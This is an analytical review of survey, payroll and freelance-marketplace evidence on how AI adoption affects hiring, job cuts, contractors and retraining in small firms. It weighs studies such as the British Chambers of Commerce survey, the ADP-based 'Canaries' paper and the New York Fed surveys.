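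With only 12 firms, the absence of cuts is not surprising, though Bharier and colleagues call it "striking". If each firm had a 6.2% chance of reporting a cut, the same as other AI users, there would still be a 46% chance that none did. Four of the 12 had bespoke AI, and allowing for their higher risk lowers that chance only to about 31%. A seven-person firm also has fewer jobs to cut than an 18-person firm. The evidence that these firms expect to hire is statistically much stronger, but it concerns plans rather than actual hiring.

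The survey also doesn't measure reduced hiring, which may be the main way firms built around AI employ fewer people than they would have ten years ago. Whether they do employ fewer depends on how much faster AI lets them grow, which the survey can't be used to estimate because it has no comparison group.

### What the Census regressions add

American data support the same conclusion as the British survey and come from a far larger sample. Roughly 21,000 respondents to the US Census Bureau's AI supplement used AI, so if 2% of them reported that it had reduced employment, the regressions are based on about 400 such cases rather than 20.

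The questionnaire, which had no bespoke category, covered AI use in 15 business functions, such as finance, customer service and marketing. It also covered changes to operations (the U.S. Census Bureau's examples are training, workflow adjustments and investment in new technology) and the tasks for which workers used AI, such as editing text or searching for information.

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms were more likely to report that employment had fallen if they used AI in more functions or had invested more in changing their operations. After controlling for both factors, the researchers found no significant link between workers' use of AI for their own tasks and lower employment.

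Workers' own use of AI may lead the firm to adopt it more widely. For example, a bookkeeper who tries ChatGPT on invoices may persuade the owner to buy software for the whole finance function. Controlling for the number of functions then removes part of the effect of the bookkeeper's experiment. The regression shows no visible link between task use and job cuts when the number of functions is held constant, but this does not mean that task use is harmless in the long run.

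The agreement between the two studies is informative because they have different weaknesses. The British result could be a fluke or specific to firms that join a chamber of commerce, but neither explanation fits the American study's national sample of employers. The American result might partly reflect firm size, since larger businesses have more functions where they can use AI and more jobs to cut, but the gap remains large in the British model, which compares firms of similar size. The American count of functions also depends less on owners' judgement than the "bespoke" label, which British owners apply to themselves.

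The two studies also share weaknesses that their agreement does not remove. Both rely on one person per firm to report the firm's AI use and judge its effect on staff. That person may be more inclined to credit a costly project with savings than a cheap subscription, because the project's price had to be justified. Both studies also observe each firm only once.

The ONS survey of June 2026 allows a third, rougher comparison, between businesses that used AI to improve their operations and those that used it for other purposes. Among those improving operations, 6% reported that AI had reduced headcount, 1% reported an increase and 63% reported no change. Most of the others were unsure or said the question did not apply. Cuts were less common among businesses that used AI for other purposes. But around 60% of AI users were trying to improve operations, and many of them presumably relied on cheap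 tools, so this category is much broader than bespoke AI.

### Did the AI cause the cuts?

Bharier and colleagues point out that firms already planning to reduce staff may choose bespoke AI as part of the plan. An owner may commission a system because it lets them save on wages. AI is then part of the cause of the job cut, though another owner who buys the same system to handle more orders need not cut anyone. Or an owner may have intended to drop the post anyway and name AI as the reason, in which case the job would have gone even without the software.

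Rising wage bills make both versions plausible. In April 2026 the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) said that labour was still firms' top cost pressure (*BCC warns of growing threat to entry-level jobs*, 2026). The BCC also blamed AI for "a sharp decline in entry-level jobs", a much stronger claim than anything in the survey, which had no question about entry-level posts.

There is less support for the idea that failing firms both buy AI and cut staff. The bespoke gap remains after Bharier and colleagues control for growth outlook, although owners gave that outlook after the cuts. In the Census data, firms that used AI more broadly also tended to perform better commercially, but that is an average, and the firms that cut staff could still be the weak ones.

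Cuts were also more common in industries where more firms use AI, whether or not the firm had a bespoke system. A one-standard-deviation rise in an industry's adoption rate roughly doubled the odds of a less favourable staffing answer. Competition may force firms to turn time saved into lower costs when rivals have the same tools, or AI may be better at the work in those industries.

The best evidence that AI in core operations can cause job cuts predates generative AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) uses Census data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and a method designed to separate cause from correlation. It finds that industrial AI led factories to shed labour, and that their productivity and profitability fell in the short run but rose later. A small design agency with a bespoke drafting tool is a very different business, but the result makes it harder to attribute the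 whole British pattern to firms that had already decided to cut jobs.

For now it seems reasonable to believe that AI built into operations causes some job cuts in small firms, but that the raw gap between 20% and 3% exaggerates how many, because firms that want to save labour probably pay for bespoke systems more often than other firms do. A follow-up of the same firms could test this by checking whether staff numbers were already falling before the system arrived.

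The 20% also cannot be applied to all British small firms with bespoke AI. Bharier and colleagues did not weight the answers, because the groups were too small. Chamber members are somewhat over-represented in manufacturing and the West Midlands and under-represented in London. They also appear to use AI more than other firms do. In the sample, 54% used it, while five months later the ONS found that 35% of businesses with at least 10 employees did, and 28% of smaller ones. Definitions account for some of that difference. When Bharier and colleagues restricted the sample to SMEs and weighted it by sector and region, the share using AI hardly changed, at 56%. But this weighting cannot correct for differences between owners who join a chamber and answer its surveys and those who don't.

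### The blurred line between generic and bespoke

The split between generic and bespoke AI was already rough when the survey took place. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that "built or bought" describes an application rather than a firm, since one firm can use several of each. Castellacci's example is KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, which bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to 200,000 pages of its own records on past projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG trained no model, and its competitors can buy the same assistant but don't have KPMG's records. A small firm that did something similar could reasonably describe its AI as either generic or bespoke in the British survey.

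Depth of use also varies among buyers of the same product. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied more than 1,500 organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organisations, and found that they differed widely in how quickly, how broadly and for what purposes they used it. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which sells the product. Firms evidently don't need custom software to rely heavily on AI. In the British survey, eight of the 12 firms where AI did at least half the work had only generic tools.

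Agents make the labels even less useful. An owner who uses an off-the-shelf agent to handle all the firm's invoices would still tick "generic", although the bookkeeper's job would change as much as if a contractor had built the system. If cuts depend on how much of a process the software takes over rather than on who built it, the 3% rate for generic tools will probably rise as agents spread. The Census approach should work better for agents because it counts the functions in which a firm uses AI, regardless of who made the software.

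## What do payroll and freelance records show that employers' answers miss?

Employers' answers about their own staff leave out positions they never filled, contractors they stopped using and jobs lost at rivals. For example, a five-person marketing agency that started using ChatGPT would still have five staff if it dropped a plan to hire a junior copywriter, stopped commissioning blog posts from a freelancer and won a client from a rival that then laid off a designer.

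Payroll records can show whether firms employ fewer junior copywriters, and freelance marketplace records can show whether clients post less writing work. Neither source records why employment or demand changed, so researchers have to infer the effect of AI from which jobs shrank and when.

### Small-business payrolls

Gusto sells payroll services to more than 400,000 small and medium-sized American businesses, and its records are the most direct evidence on hiring in small firms. According to Gusto's *The Reality of AI's Impact on Small Businesses*, small firms had 9.6% more employees in November 2025 than in January 2023, but only 3.4% more in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as administrative assistance, customer service and software development. If employment in those occupations had grown as fast as the total, it would have been about 6% higher in November 2025.

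Young workers account for the slowdown. In occupations highly exposed to AI, headcount fell among workers aged 22 to 28 and rose among older ones. Gusto suggests that employers now prefer experienced people who can exercise judgment and use AI tools, because software does more of the routine work that beginners used to do.

Gusto gives more prominence to a second analysis, of about 7,700 small businesses over nearly three years. When the AI exposure of a firm's workforce rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's monthly revenue was about 2.2% higher six months later, or roughly $53,800 a year for a typical firm. Firms whose exposure had risen also had slightly more employees six months later. Gusto concludes that AI is not a "jobs apocalypse" for small businesses.

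That conclusion does not follow, because a firm's exposure is the average exposure score of its employees' occupations, not a measure of whether they use AI. An invented firm with four plumbers who score 5% each and an office worker who scores 60% would average 16%, close to the real average of 16.4% among Gusto's customers in January 2023. If the firm hires a second office worker, its exposure rises to 23%, even if nobody there has ever used ChatGPT. Owners tend to add office staff when business is going well, so such firms might well have higher revenue and more employees half a year later.

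The measure works even less well when AI does replace someone. If the plumbing firm lets its office worker go and uses software for the paperwork, its exposure falls from 16% to 5%. Gusto's data would then show a firm with lower exposure and fewer staff, which could strengthen the apparent link between exposure and employment growth. The panel therefore can't show whether AI adds or removes jobs in small firms. The slow growth in highly exposed occupations is better evidence because it tracks the jobs AI could affect, although it could have other causes.

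### Young workers who were not hired

A much larger payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), found the same pattern, mostly in bigger firms. It used records from ADP, another payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

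This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Employers who report no layoffs because of AI may therefore be right, even if young people are finding it harder to get a first job.

Most owners would probably not notice the shortfall in jobs for young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of ADP's sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 among that 57% comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. In a ten-person firm with the same mix of workers, that would be about an eighth of one job over three and a half years. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about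 4%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the shortfall, but they tested several rival explanations. They did this by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth while holding other occupational features constant. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in firms that ADP could follow from 2018.

| Held constant | Gap in growth, percentage points |
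|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Scope for remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 explains almost none of the gap. Remote work explains little of it here, although Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much more. Education explains the most, and controlling for it halves the gap. With all three controls, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance.

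The main dispute is over how to read the education result. Jobs that require a degree may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. In that case, the smaller gap is the better estimate. But generative AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates could remove part of AI's effect.

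Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic, and some of their later decline reversed that boom. By November 2022 they were back to roughly their 2018–19 position relative to other occupations. They then fell about 17 points further, which a return to normal would not explain.

The strongest sign that AI plays a part comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to separate uses that automate a task from uses that help a person do it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations with more automating use, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in that use, but had no such link with uses that help a person do the task.

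### Does the shortfall reach small firms?

ADP's sample is a poor guide to the smallest employers. Very few of its firms have fewer than ten employees, and the main results do not separate small firms from large ones. An appendix repeats one analysis and raises the minimum number of workers required in each exposure group step by step. For the most exposed occupations, the estimated decline for young workers within the same firm is about 7% with almost no minimum and about 5% with a minimum of 100, though the 5% estimate is not statistically significant. For the second-most exposed group, the estimated decline grows slightly as the minimum rises. These tests remove small firms from the sample, but none is limited to small firms.

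The main sample also includes only firms that were ADP clients in every month from January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that some of the missing entry-level jobs may have moved to small new businesses that ADP rarely serves. If so, the 19% would overstate the loss to young workers as a whole. Gusto's results make it less likely that small firms took in all of these workers, since young people's headcount in exposed jobs also fell among Gusto's customers. But those customers may not be typical either. They grew by 9.6%, while all private employment in the US grew by 2.8% over a longer period, November 2022 to June 2026, according to official figures in the Stanford paper.

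The American Community Survey, a government survey of households, includes people who work for small employers. From 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of only 2.2 points for young workers between the most and least exposed occupations, which is within the margin of error, while ADP's data show a gap of 13.2 points. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. This suggests that the decline in those industries is not limited to ADP's clients, so it may well extend to small accountancy firms and design studios.

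Tax and employment records show a similar trend. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, groups workers by industry and state. After statistical adjustment, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these groups fell by 12% over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. ADP supplied the data for the Stanford study and supports the Stanford lab that helped to fund it, but had no role in Tucker's result.

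### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Payments to AI companies show actual use, which exposure scores cannot. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp's records of business spending to staff numbers that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. The data cover 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

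According to the study, the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had on average 10% more workers over the first two years than they would otherwise have had, and 12% more entry-level workers. Other adopters had no significant change. The heavy spenders had only about 27 workers on average, so the result applies mainly to small firms. For a firm of that size, the gain is two to three people, including about one in an entry-level job.

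This result and the Stanford one can both be true, even though they seem opposed. The 1,664 heavy spenders employed less than 2% of the workers in the Ramp sample, so a 12% rise in their junior staff would hardly affect overall employment. Results also depend on how a study defines adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment fell at firms that advertised for dedicated AI staff.

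The larger problem is that firms that are already growing are more likely to buy AI. The typical heavy spender grew by 8.9% in the year before it adopted AI, while the typical firm that never adopted it grew by 1.6% in the year to December 2024. Venture capital had funded 34% of adopters and 9.5% of the firms that never adopted.

Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms that would later spend at a similar level but had not yet started. If the method worked perfectly, the two groups would have followed the same trend before adoption. For total headcount among heavy spenders, they differed significantly in 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months tested, whereas chance alone would produce a significant difference in about one month in twenty.

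Even if two groups of firms had identical past growth, they could differ in what else happened when one group adopted AI. A start-up that has just raised money may sign up for AI tools and begin hiring in the same month. Comparing it with later adopters does not correct for this, because they may not have raised their money yet.

The size of the estimates adds to the doubt. Headcount was about 32% higher after 18 months and 57% higher after 24, although few firms had been using AI that long. The average heavy spender initially paid about $34 a month per employee, or $900 for the whole firm. It is hard to believe that software at this price led a 27-person firm to hire 15 more people. New funding or strong product sales seems a more likely cause of much of the growth, and either could also have paid for the software.

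By sector, the gain was statistically significant only in information, which includes software and media companies. It was about 13% there, and the two groups had not differed significantly in any earlier month. So AI may well have helped some small software firms to grow. The results provide much less evidence about shops or building firms. Ramp, Revelio and Gusto all sell services to businesses and benefit when their customers grow.

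None of the payroll or staffing studies compares small firms with large ones.

| Study | Measure of AI | Result for junior workers | Firm size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusto | Exposure of occupations | Headcount fell at ages 22–28 in highly exposed jobs | Small and medium-sized firms only |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Exposure of occupations | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25 in exposed jobs | Mostly larger firms, no breakdown |
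| *You’re (not) Hired* | Exposure of industries within states | 12% fall at ages 22–24 in the most exposed | Main result not separated by size |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Payments to AI companies | 12% rise in entry-level jobs at heavy spenders | Heavy spenders average 27 workers, no breakdown |

### Jobs lost at rivals

Some of the adopters' growth may have come from taking business from other firms. A study that follows only the adopters would then count the jobs they gained but not the jobs their competitors lost. The same problem arises in studies of firms that buy industrial robots. Measuring the net effect would require following the competitors too.

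The Ramp data include 15,926 firms that never adopted AI by the study's definition. Their headcount stayed comparatively flat while adopters grew, so there is no sign of a general collapse, but modest losses would not be detectable in the data. A 10% gain at the heavy spenders is roughly 4,500 jobs, and the firms that never adopted employed about 1.65 million people. If all of those jobs had come from the firms that never adopted, their employment would have fallen by less than 0.3%.

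Such losses would also fall unevenly. A software start-up that uses AI might threaten a small web-design firm, but not a bakery. It would be useful to compare non-adopters that compete with heavy AI users to non-adopters in the same industry and area that don't, but Kharazian and colleagues did not do this. Payroll data could also miss the worst cases, because a firm that closes drops out of any sample that requires continuous records.

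### Contractors no longer used

Small firms seem to cut outside work more readily than staff. In the OECD's survey of SMEs in late 2024, 14% of those using generative AI said it had reduced their reliance on external contractors, while 9% said it had reduced their need for staff. The firms that reported relying less on contractors made up about 4% of all SMEs, including non-users. An owner can usually stop using a freelancer without a formal dismissal, and the freelancer never appears in the firm's headcount.

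The OECD figure does not show how much work contractors lost. Data from online marketplaces such as Upwork, where clients hire freelancers for individual projects, partly fill this gap. The first studies covered the early chatbots and image generators. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes research by Demirci and colleagues, who found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost both jobs and earnings. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that short-term writing and translation jobs declined most. The same research found that demand rose for skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning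 but fell for novices in those fields.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses spending records from Ramp to track businesses that had paid freelance marketplaces in both of the first two quarters of 2022. The marketplaces' share of their total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025.

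Part of that decline would probably have happened without AI. Stevens selected firms that were using freelancers in early 2022, so their freelance spending was more likely to fall than to rise. A firm that paid for a new website that spring, for example, may not have needed another one. Stevens also found that the businesses most dependent on freelancers made the largest cuts and spent more on AI. This is consistent with AI replacing freelancers, but these businesses also had the most freelance spending to cut.

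For each dollar that the most dependent firms stopped spending on marketplaces, their spending on AI rose by only three cents. In the next group it rose by 30 cents. Stevens, who works for Ramp, reads this as evidence of large savings but notes that the data omit costs such as extra engineers. They also omit employees' time. If an office manager now writes the newsletter with ChatGPT instead of paying a freelancer $200, the firm saves most of the fee but uses an hour or two of the manager's week. The manager's role has grown and the freelancer has lost the work, but the firm's headcount hasn't changed.

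Freelancers who still find work may face more competition on price. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) examined 2.26 million Upwork contracts won by 49,610 freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. They built a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win and measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of experience, qualifications and reputation fell by about 7.8% in the most AI-exposed categories relative to a category with no exposure. The contribution of price rose by about 1.1%, and work shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

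Siddiq and Zhang argue that clients see less difference between freelancers when AI can improve weaker freelancers' work. This would help explain why Hui and colleagues found larger losses among top freelancers. However, the sample includes only people whose profiles were still visible in March 2026, so it leaves out anyone who had closed their account, perhaps for lack of work.

The most recent figures come from OpenAI and Upwork. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, published in November 2026, compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations sampled but only 1.3% of Upwork posts. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall, which implies that total posts fell too. Video and animation, which people seldom do in ChatGPT,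 grew by about a third relative to the marketplace as a whole.

Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit a pattern of substitution. In these, work that people used ChatGPT for relatively often lost share on Upwork, while work they used it for less gained share. Web development was one of the 20 that did not fit. It lost almost two percentage points of share in the year to the first half of 2026, although it made up less than 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations. This may not be evidence against substitution, because many people who build websites with AI probably use specialised coding tools, which the comparison does not cover.

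Clients also want new kinds of work. Job posts that involve AI, such as adding a chatbot to an application or correcting AI output, had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. Growth in this work does not make up for losses elsewhere, because a copywriter who loses blog work may not be able to take on an AI integration project. Neither OpenAI nor Upwork is neutral, since OpenAI benefits if people use ChatGPT for more of their work and Upwork needs clients to keep hiring freelancers.

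These findings do not carry over directly to a small firm's own employees. Online marketplaces are a small part of the labour market. *AI and jobs*, the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, points out that most of the work on them consists of short individual contracts. A client can use ChatGPT to write a single article more easily than to replace an employee who also answers the phone and knows the customers. The marketplace studies also do not separate small clients from large ones in their main results. Some of the losses fall abroad and so do not appear in the national statistics of the client's country. *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, for instance, is about freelancers in Bangladesh, who compete for clients in richer countries.

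### New firms with fewer staff

Payroll studies also reveal little about firms that start small and stay small. The main ADP sample excludes any business founded after January 2021, and the Ramp study excludes firms with fewer than five workers. A start-up may open with four people when a similar one would once have needed six, but it has dismissed nobody and has no earlier headcount for comparison.

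Early evidence suggests that start-ups built around AI have fewer employees, and that those employees are more technical and more senior. It comes from two 2026 studies, by Gupta and colleagues and by Kim and Koning, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. The 12 AI-heavy firms in the British Chambers of Commerce survey, which typically had about seven people, look similar. But start-ups with venture capital are a very small share of new businesses, and a new café, for example, has little reason to staff itself the same way.

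Smaller start-ups do not necessarily mean fewer jobs in total. If each new firm began with 20% fewer employees, 25% more firms would provide the same number of jobs. US business applications are well above their pre-pandemic level, but many applicants never hire anyone. Gusto suggests that weak hiring will push more young people to start businesses. A 24-year-old designer who works alone after failing to find a job would then count as a new small business.

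## Do small firms retrain their workers, and does training protect jobs?

Payroll records don't show whether a firm trained its workers, so the evidence on training comes from surveys. In the best-known American surveys, employers that use AI report retraining workers far more often than laying them off. But most of that training helps people do their current jobs, and British firms that plan to train workers are more likely than others to expect staff cuts.

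### Retraining and layoffs in New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August since 2024. The table combines results from its *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The first row shows the share of all service firms, and the other rows show the share of service firms using AI. All figures cover the six months before each survey.

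| Service firms | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| Retrained workers because of AI | 24% | Just over a third | Just over a third |
| Laid workers off because of AI | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer than they would have without AI | Not asked | 12% | 15% |
| Hired more because of AI | 5% | 11% | 13% |

The share of all service firms that retrained workers rose from 6% in 2024 to about 14% in 2025 and 21% in 2026, because many more firms now use AI. The rate among AI users did not change after 2025. Among manufacturers that use AI, the rate fell from 31% in 2024 to 14% in 2025, then rose to just over 20% in 2026. The 2024 figure is based on few firms, since only 16% of manufacturers used AI that year. No manufacturer reported a layoff because of AI in any of the three years.

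The New York Fed sends its monthly questionnaires to over 300 executives. About two-thirds of participating firms have 100 or fewer employees, but some have thousands (*Tracking the Economy in Real‑Time Through Regional Business Surveys*, 2025). Larger firms use AI more often, so they probably make up more than a third of the AI users in the table. The New York Fed does not publish the AI results by firm size.

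The layoff figures are also based on very few firms. Even if every executive had replied and they all ran service firms, the 4% in 2026 would be fewer than ten firms, and the 1% a year earlier would be one or two. The increase could easily be due to chance, and so could the fall from 10% to 1% the year before.

The New York Fed concludes that existing workers are much more likely to be retrained than replaced, but its percentages count firms, not workers. A hypothetical firm with 50 employees that shows two of them how to use ChatGPT and dismisses five would count once among the firms that retrain and once among the firms that lay off workers. The retrained and laid-off workers may also differ in education. In the 2024 survey, most of the workers service firms laid off had at most a high school diploma, while the large majority of those retrained had at least some college or technical training.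 This suggests, though only weakly because there were so few layoffs, that firms were not choosing between training and dismissing the same person.

### What firms teach

Most of the New York firms used retraining to help people do their current jobs better, rather than to prepare them for a different occupation. They taught staff the basics of AI, how to use a particular chatbot or assistant, how to write prompts and how to automate repetitive tasks. Some training was specific to a function, such as creating social media posts for marketing. Many firms also taught people to check the output, protect data and avoid relying too heavily on the software. Some held formal workshops or brought in consultants, while in others colleagues showed one another what they had learned.

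This training may reach only a few people in each firm. At the median service firm using AI, 17% of workers used it, or about two people in a firm of 12. At the median manufacturer, 7% did.

The training does not cover all the skills that employers say they need. In the British Chambers of Commerce survey of early 2026, Bharier and colleagues found that 31% of AI users needed more AI literacy, 17% more technical or analytical skills and 18% more communication and interpersonal skills. The New York Fed's description of the training does not include anything on dealing with customers or colleagues. Firms may see those skills as something to hire for, or may not see such training as a response to AI.

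Training someone to do a job faster does not make the job safer if the firm has no other work to fill the time saved. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports May 2026 survey responses from businesses in Arkansas and parts of six neighbouring states. A restaurant operator said that AI order-taking had eliminated a drive-through position. Learning the ordering software would not have saved that position. The worker would have needed training for a different job in the restaurant, and the restaurant would have needed an opening. An accounting firm said that AI had raised its capacity by 30% to 40% and reduced the need for a planned expansion of staff. Training its existing accountants would not help the people it might otherwise have hired.

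In the St. Louis Fed's sample, 49% of respondents expected AI to have no noticeable effect on staffing over the next 12 months, nearly 20% expected slight reductions, and about 18% expected the mix of skills to change instead of the headcount. The Fed does not report a retraining rate. It also does not give the size of the firms, and its respondents include a hospital system, so these figures can't be taken to represent small firms.

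### How often small firms train

In the OECD's late 2024 survey of SMEs, a third or fewer of the firms using generative AI were taking steps to train staff. The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium sized enterprises* gives the rates for four countries, along with the share of firms that said generative AI had increased their skill needs.

| SMEs using generative AI, late 2024 | Employees take part in AI training | Skill needs increased |
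|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Germany | 23.2% | 17.0% |
| UK | 24.0% | 38.6% |
| Canada | 29.4% | 27.7% |

Training rates may be low partly because firms see little need for training. In Japan, where training was rarest, very few firms thought they needed more skilled staff because of AI. The UK was the only country where the share of firms reporting greater skill needs clearly exceeded the share training anyone. The published figures do not show whether the firms that trained were the ones that reported greater needs.

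Training is even rarer as a share of all SMEs, including those that do not use generative AI. In Germany, 39% of SMEs used it, so about 9% of all SMEs both used it and had employees in AI training. In Japan, fewer than 3% did both.

The OECD and New York Fed surveys do not establish that small firms train less than larger ones, although there are good reasons to expect it. A third of service firms in New York retrained workers, which is more than the OECD found among small firms, but most of that gap may be due to timing. In August 2024, a few months before the OECD's interviews, the New York rate was 24%, almost the same as the OECD's rates for Germany and the UK. The questions also differ, since the New York Fed asked about the previous six months and the OECD asked about current participation.

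Figures from workers look much lower. In May 2026, about one in ten people working in small American firms said they had been offered formal AI training, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026). Half of the workers surveyed used AI at work. Even if every offer had gone to an AI user, about four in five users would not have received one.

That result is compatible with the New York survey. If a third of AI-using firms trained only the workers who use AI, and those workers were 17% of staff, about 6% of all workers in these firms would have had training. The foundation also asked only about formal training, which excludes informal help such as a demonstration by a colleague. It has an interest in the result because it is working with local chambers to bring basic AI training to 10,000 small businesses.

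### Why small firms train less

Across OECD countries, people most often cite a lack of time because of work as the barrier to taking job-related courses. The OECD points out that small firms have less room to release staff from work that brings in revenue. A five-person shop loses a fifth of its staff for the day if one person takes a day's course, and has to close if all five go at once.

Training also costs small firms more per person. Suppose a trainer charges $2,000 a day and can teach up to 25 people at once. A firm with 50 employees would need two days and pay $80 per employee, while a firm with five would pay $400. The small firm could use a public course or a free online one instead, but the material would be less likely to fit its work.

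Another worry is that trained workers will leave. Knowing how to write prompts or check a chatbot's output is useful to almost any employer, so a rival can offer the trained worker a higher wage without having paid for the course. This matters more for lessons in ChatGPT than for training on a system that only one firm uses. Most of the training the New York firms described taught skills that workers could use at other firms.

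Bianchini and colleagues report that 38% of SMEs in an OECD survey named lack of time for training as a barrier to using digital tools, while 23% named the cost of training. The survey, conducted in late 2025 and early 2026, covered SMEs on online platforms. Its sample was not representative, and the question covered all digital tools, not only generative AI. Still, the results suggest that a grant for course fees would not solve the more common problem unless it also paid for the hours away from work.

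Many of these firms find digital skills elsewhere: 32% used internet searches, 29% hired consultants, 24% asked friends and family, and 21% used generative AI itself. An owner who asks ChatGPT how to set up a spreadsheet learns something, but a survey of training would probably miss it. The results can be uneven, because nobody checks what the owner has learned.

Some owners may not arrange AI training because they do not realise that the tools their workers use are AI. *Bridging the AI Skills Gap in Small and Medium Sized Organizations in Canada* (Blanchette, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by BDC, Canada's development bank for businesses, in which 39% of SMEs said they used AI. The share rose to 66% when the bank gave examples.

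A lack of skills also discourages firms from adopting AI. Half of the SMEs in the OECD's 2024 survey that did not use generative AI said their employees lacked the skills for it. In New York in 2026, about a third of non-users said they had no staff with the technical skills to use AI effectively, while cost was among the least common reasons for not using it. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, reports that public workforce agencies in the bank's region are offering grants and that the biggest need may be basic training for businesses still experimenting. In Japan, Korea and Greece, however, fewer than 5% of the SMEs that Bianchini and colleagues surveyed had received government-supported training for digital tools.

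### Training plans and expected job cuts

A firm that invests in training its workers may not intend to keep them. In the British Chambers of Commerce survey, Bharier and colleagues found that about 38% of all firms planned to invest in job-specific AI training over the next 12 months. Among firms using AI, 14% of those with training plans expected AI to reduce their headcount over the same period, compared with 4% of those without.

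The published percentages imply that about 175 firms using AI had training plans and 98 did not. On that estimate, roughly 25 of the firms with plans expected cuts, as did four of those without. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. But if only four more firms without plans had expected cuts, the shares would be 14% with plans and 8% without, a difference chance could easily explain.

Bharier and colleagues compared firms of similar size, sector, region, growth outlook and finances. Those with training plans had about 3.5 times higher odds of expecting job cuts than firms without them. The estimate rose to 8.1 when firms with missing data were dropped, so the way the researchers filled in missing data doesn't explain the link, but its size is very uncertain.

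Bharier and colleagues call the pattern "replace and train". On this reading, a firm uses AI to save labour, cuts some posts and trains the remaining staff to work with the new system. A wholesaler with 12 employees might buy software that processes orders, lay off one of its three order clerks and teach the other two to handle the cases the software gets wrong. The training would be part of the same reorganisation that removes the job. The researchers contrast this with "train and grow", in which a firm trains people because it plans to expand.

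Another explanation is that deeper adoption of AI leads firms both to train workers and to cut jobs. A firm that rebuilds its operations around AI has more to teach its workers, and more labour to save, than one that uses ChatGPT for the occasional email. If so, training might have no effect of its own on jobs, or might even save some that the firm would otherwise have cut.

The survey offers some support for this. Firms that had restructured roles because of AI had nearly four times the odds of planning more training and were also much more likely to expect cuts. When Bharier and colleagues accounted for both restructuring and bespoke AI, the odds ratio between training and expected cuts fell from 3.5 to 2.9 and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Restructuring (odds ratio 5.7) and bespoke AI (4.1) were both stronger predictors of expected cuts than training was.

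Deeper adoption could still explain the remaining link, because the analysis recorded only whether a firm had bespoke AI and whether it had restructured any roles. A firm that had redefined one job counted the same as one that had redefined ten, though the second probably needs more training and can save more labour. A training budget may just be another sign of how seriously a firm is taking AI. Both readings can also be true of the same firm, as with the wholesaler in the example, a deep adopter that replaces one clerk and trains two.

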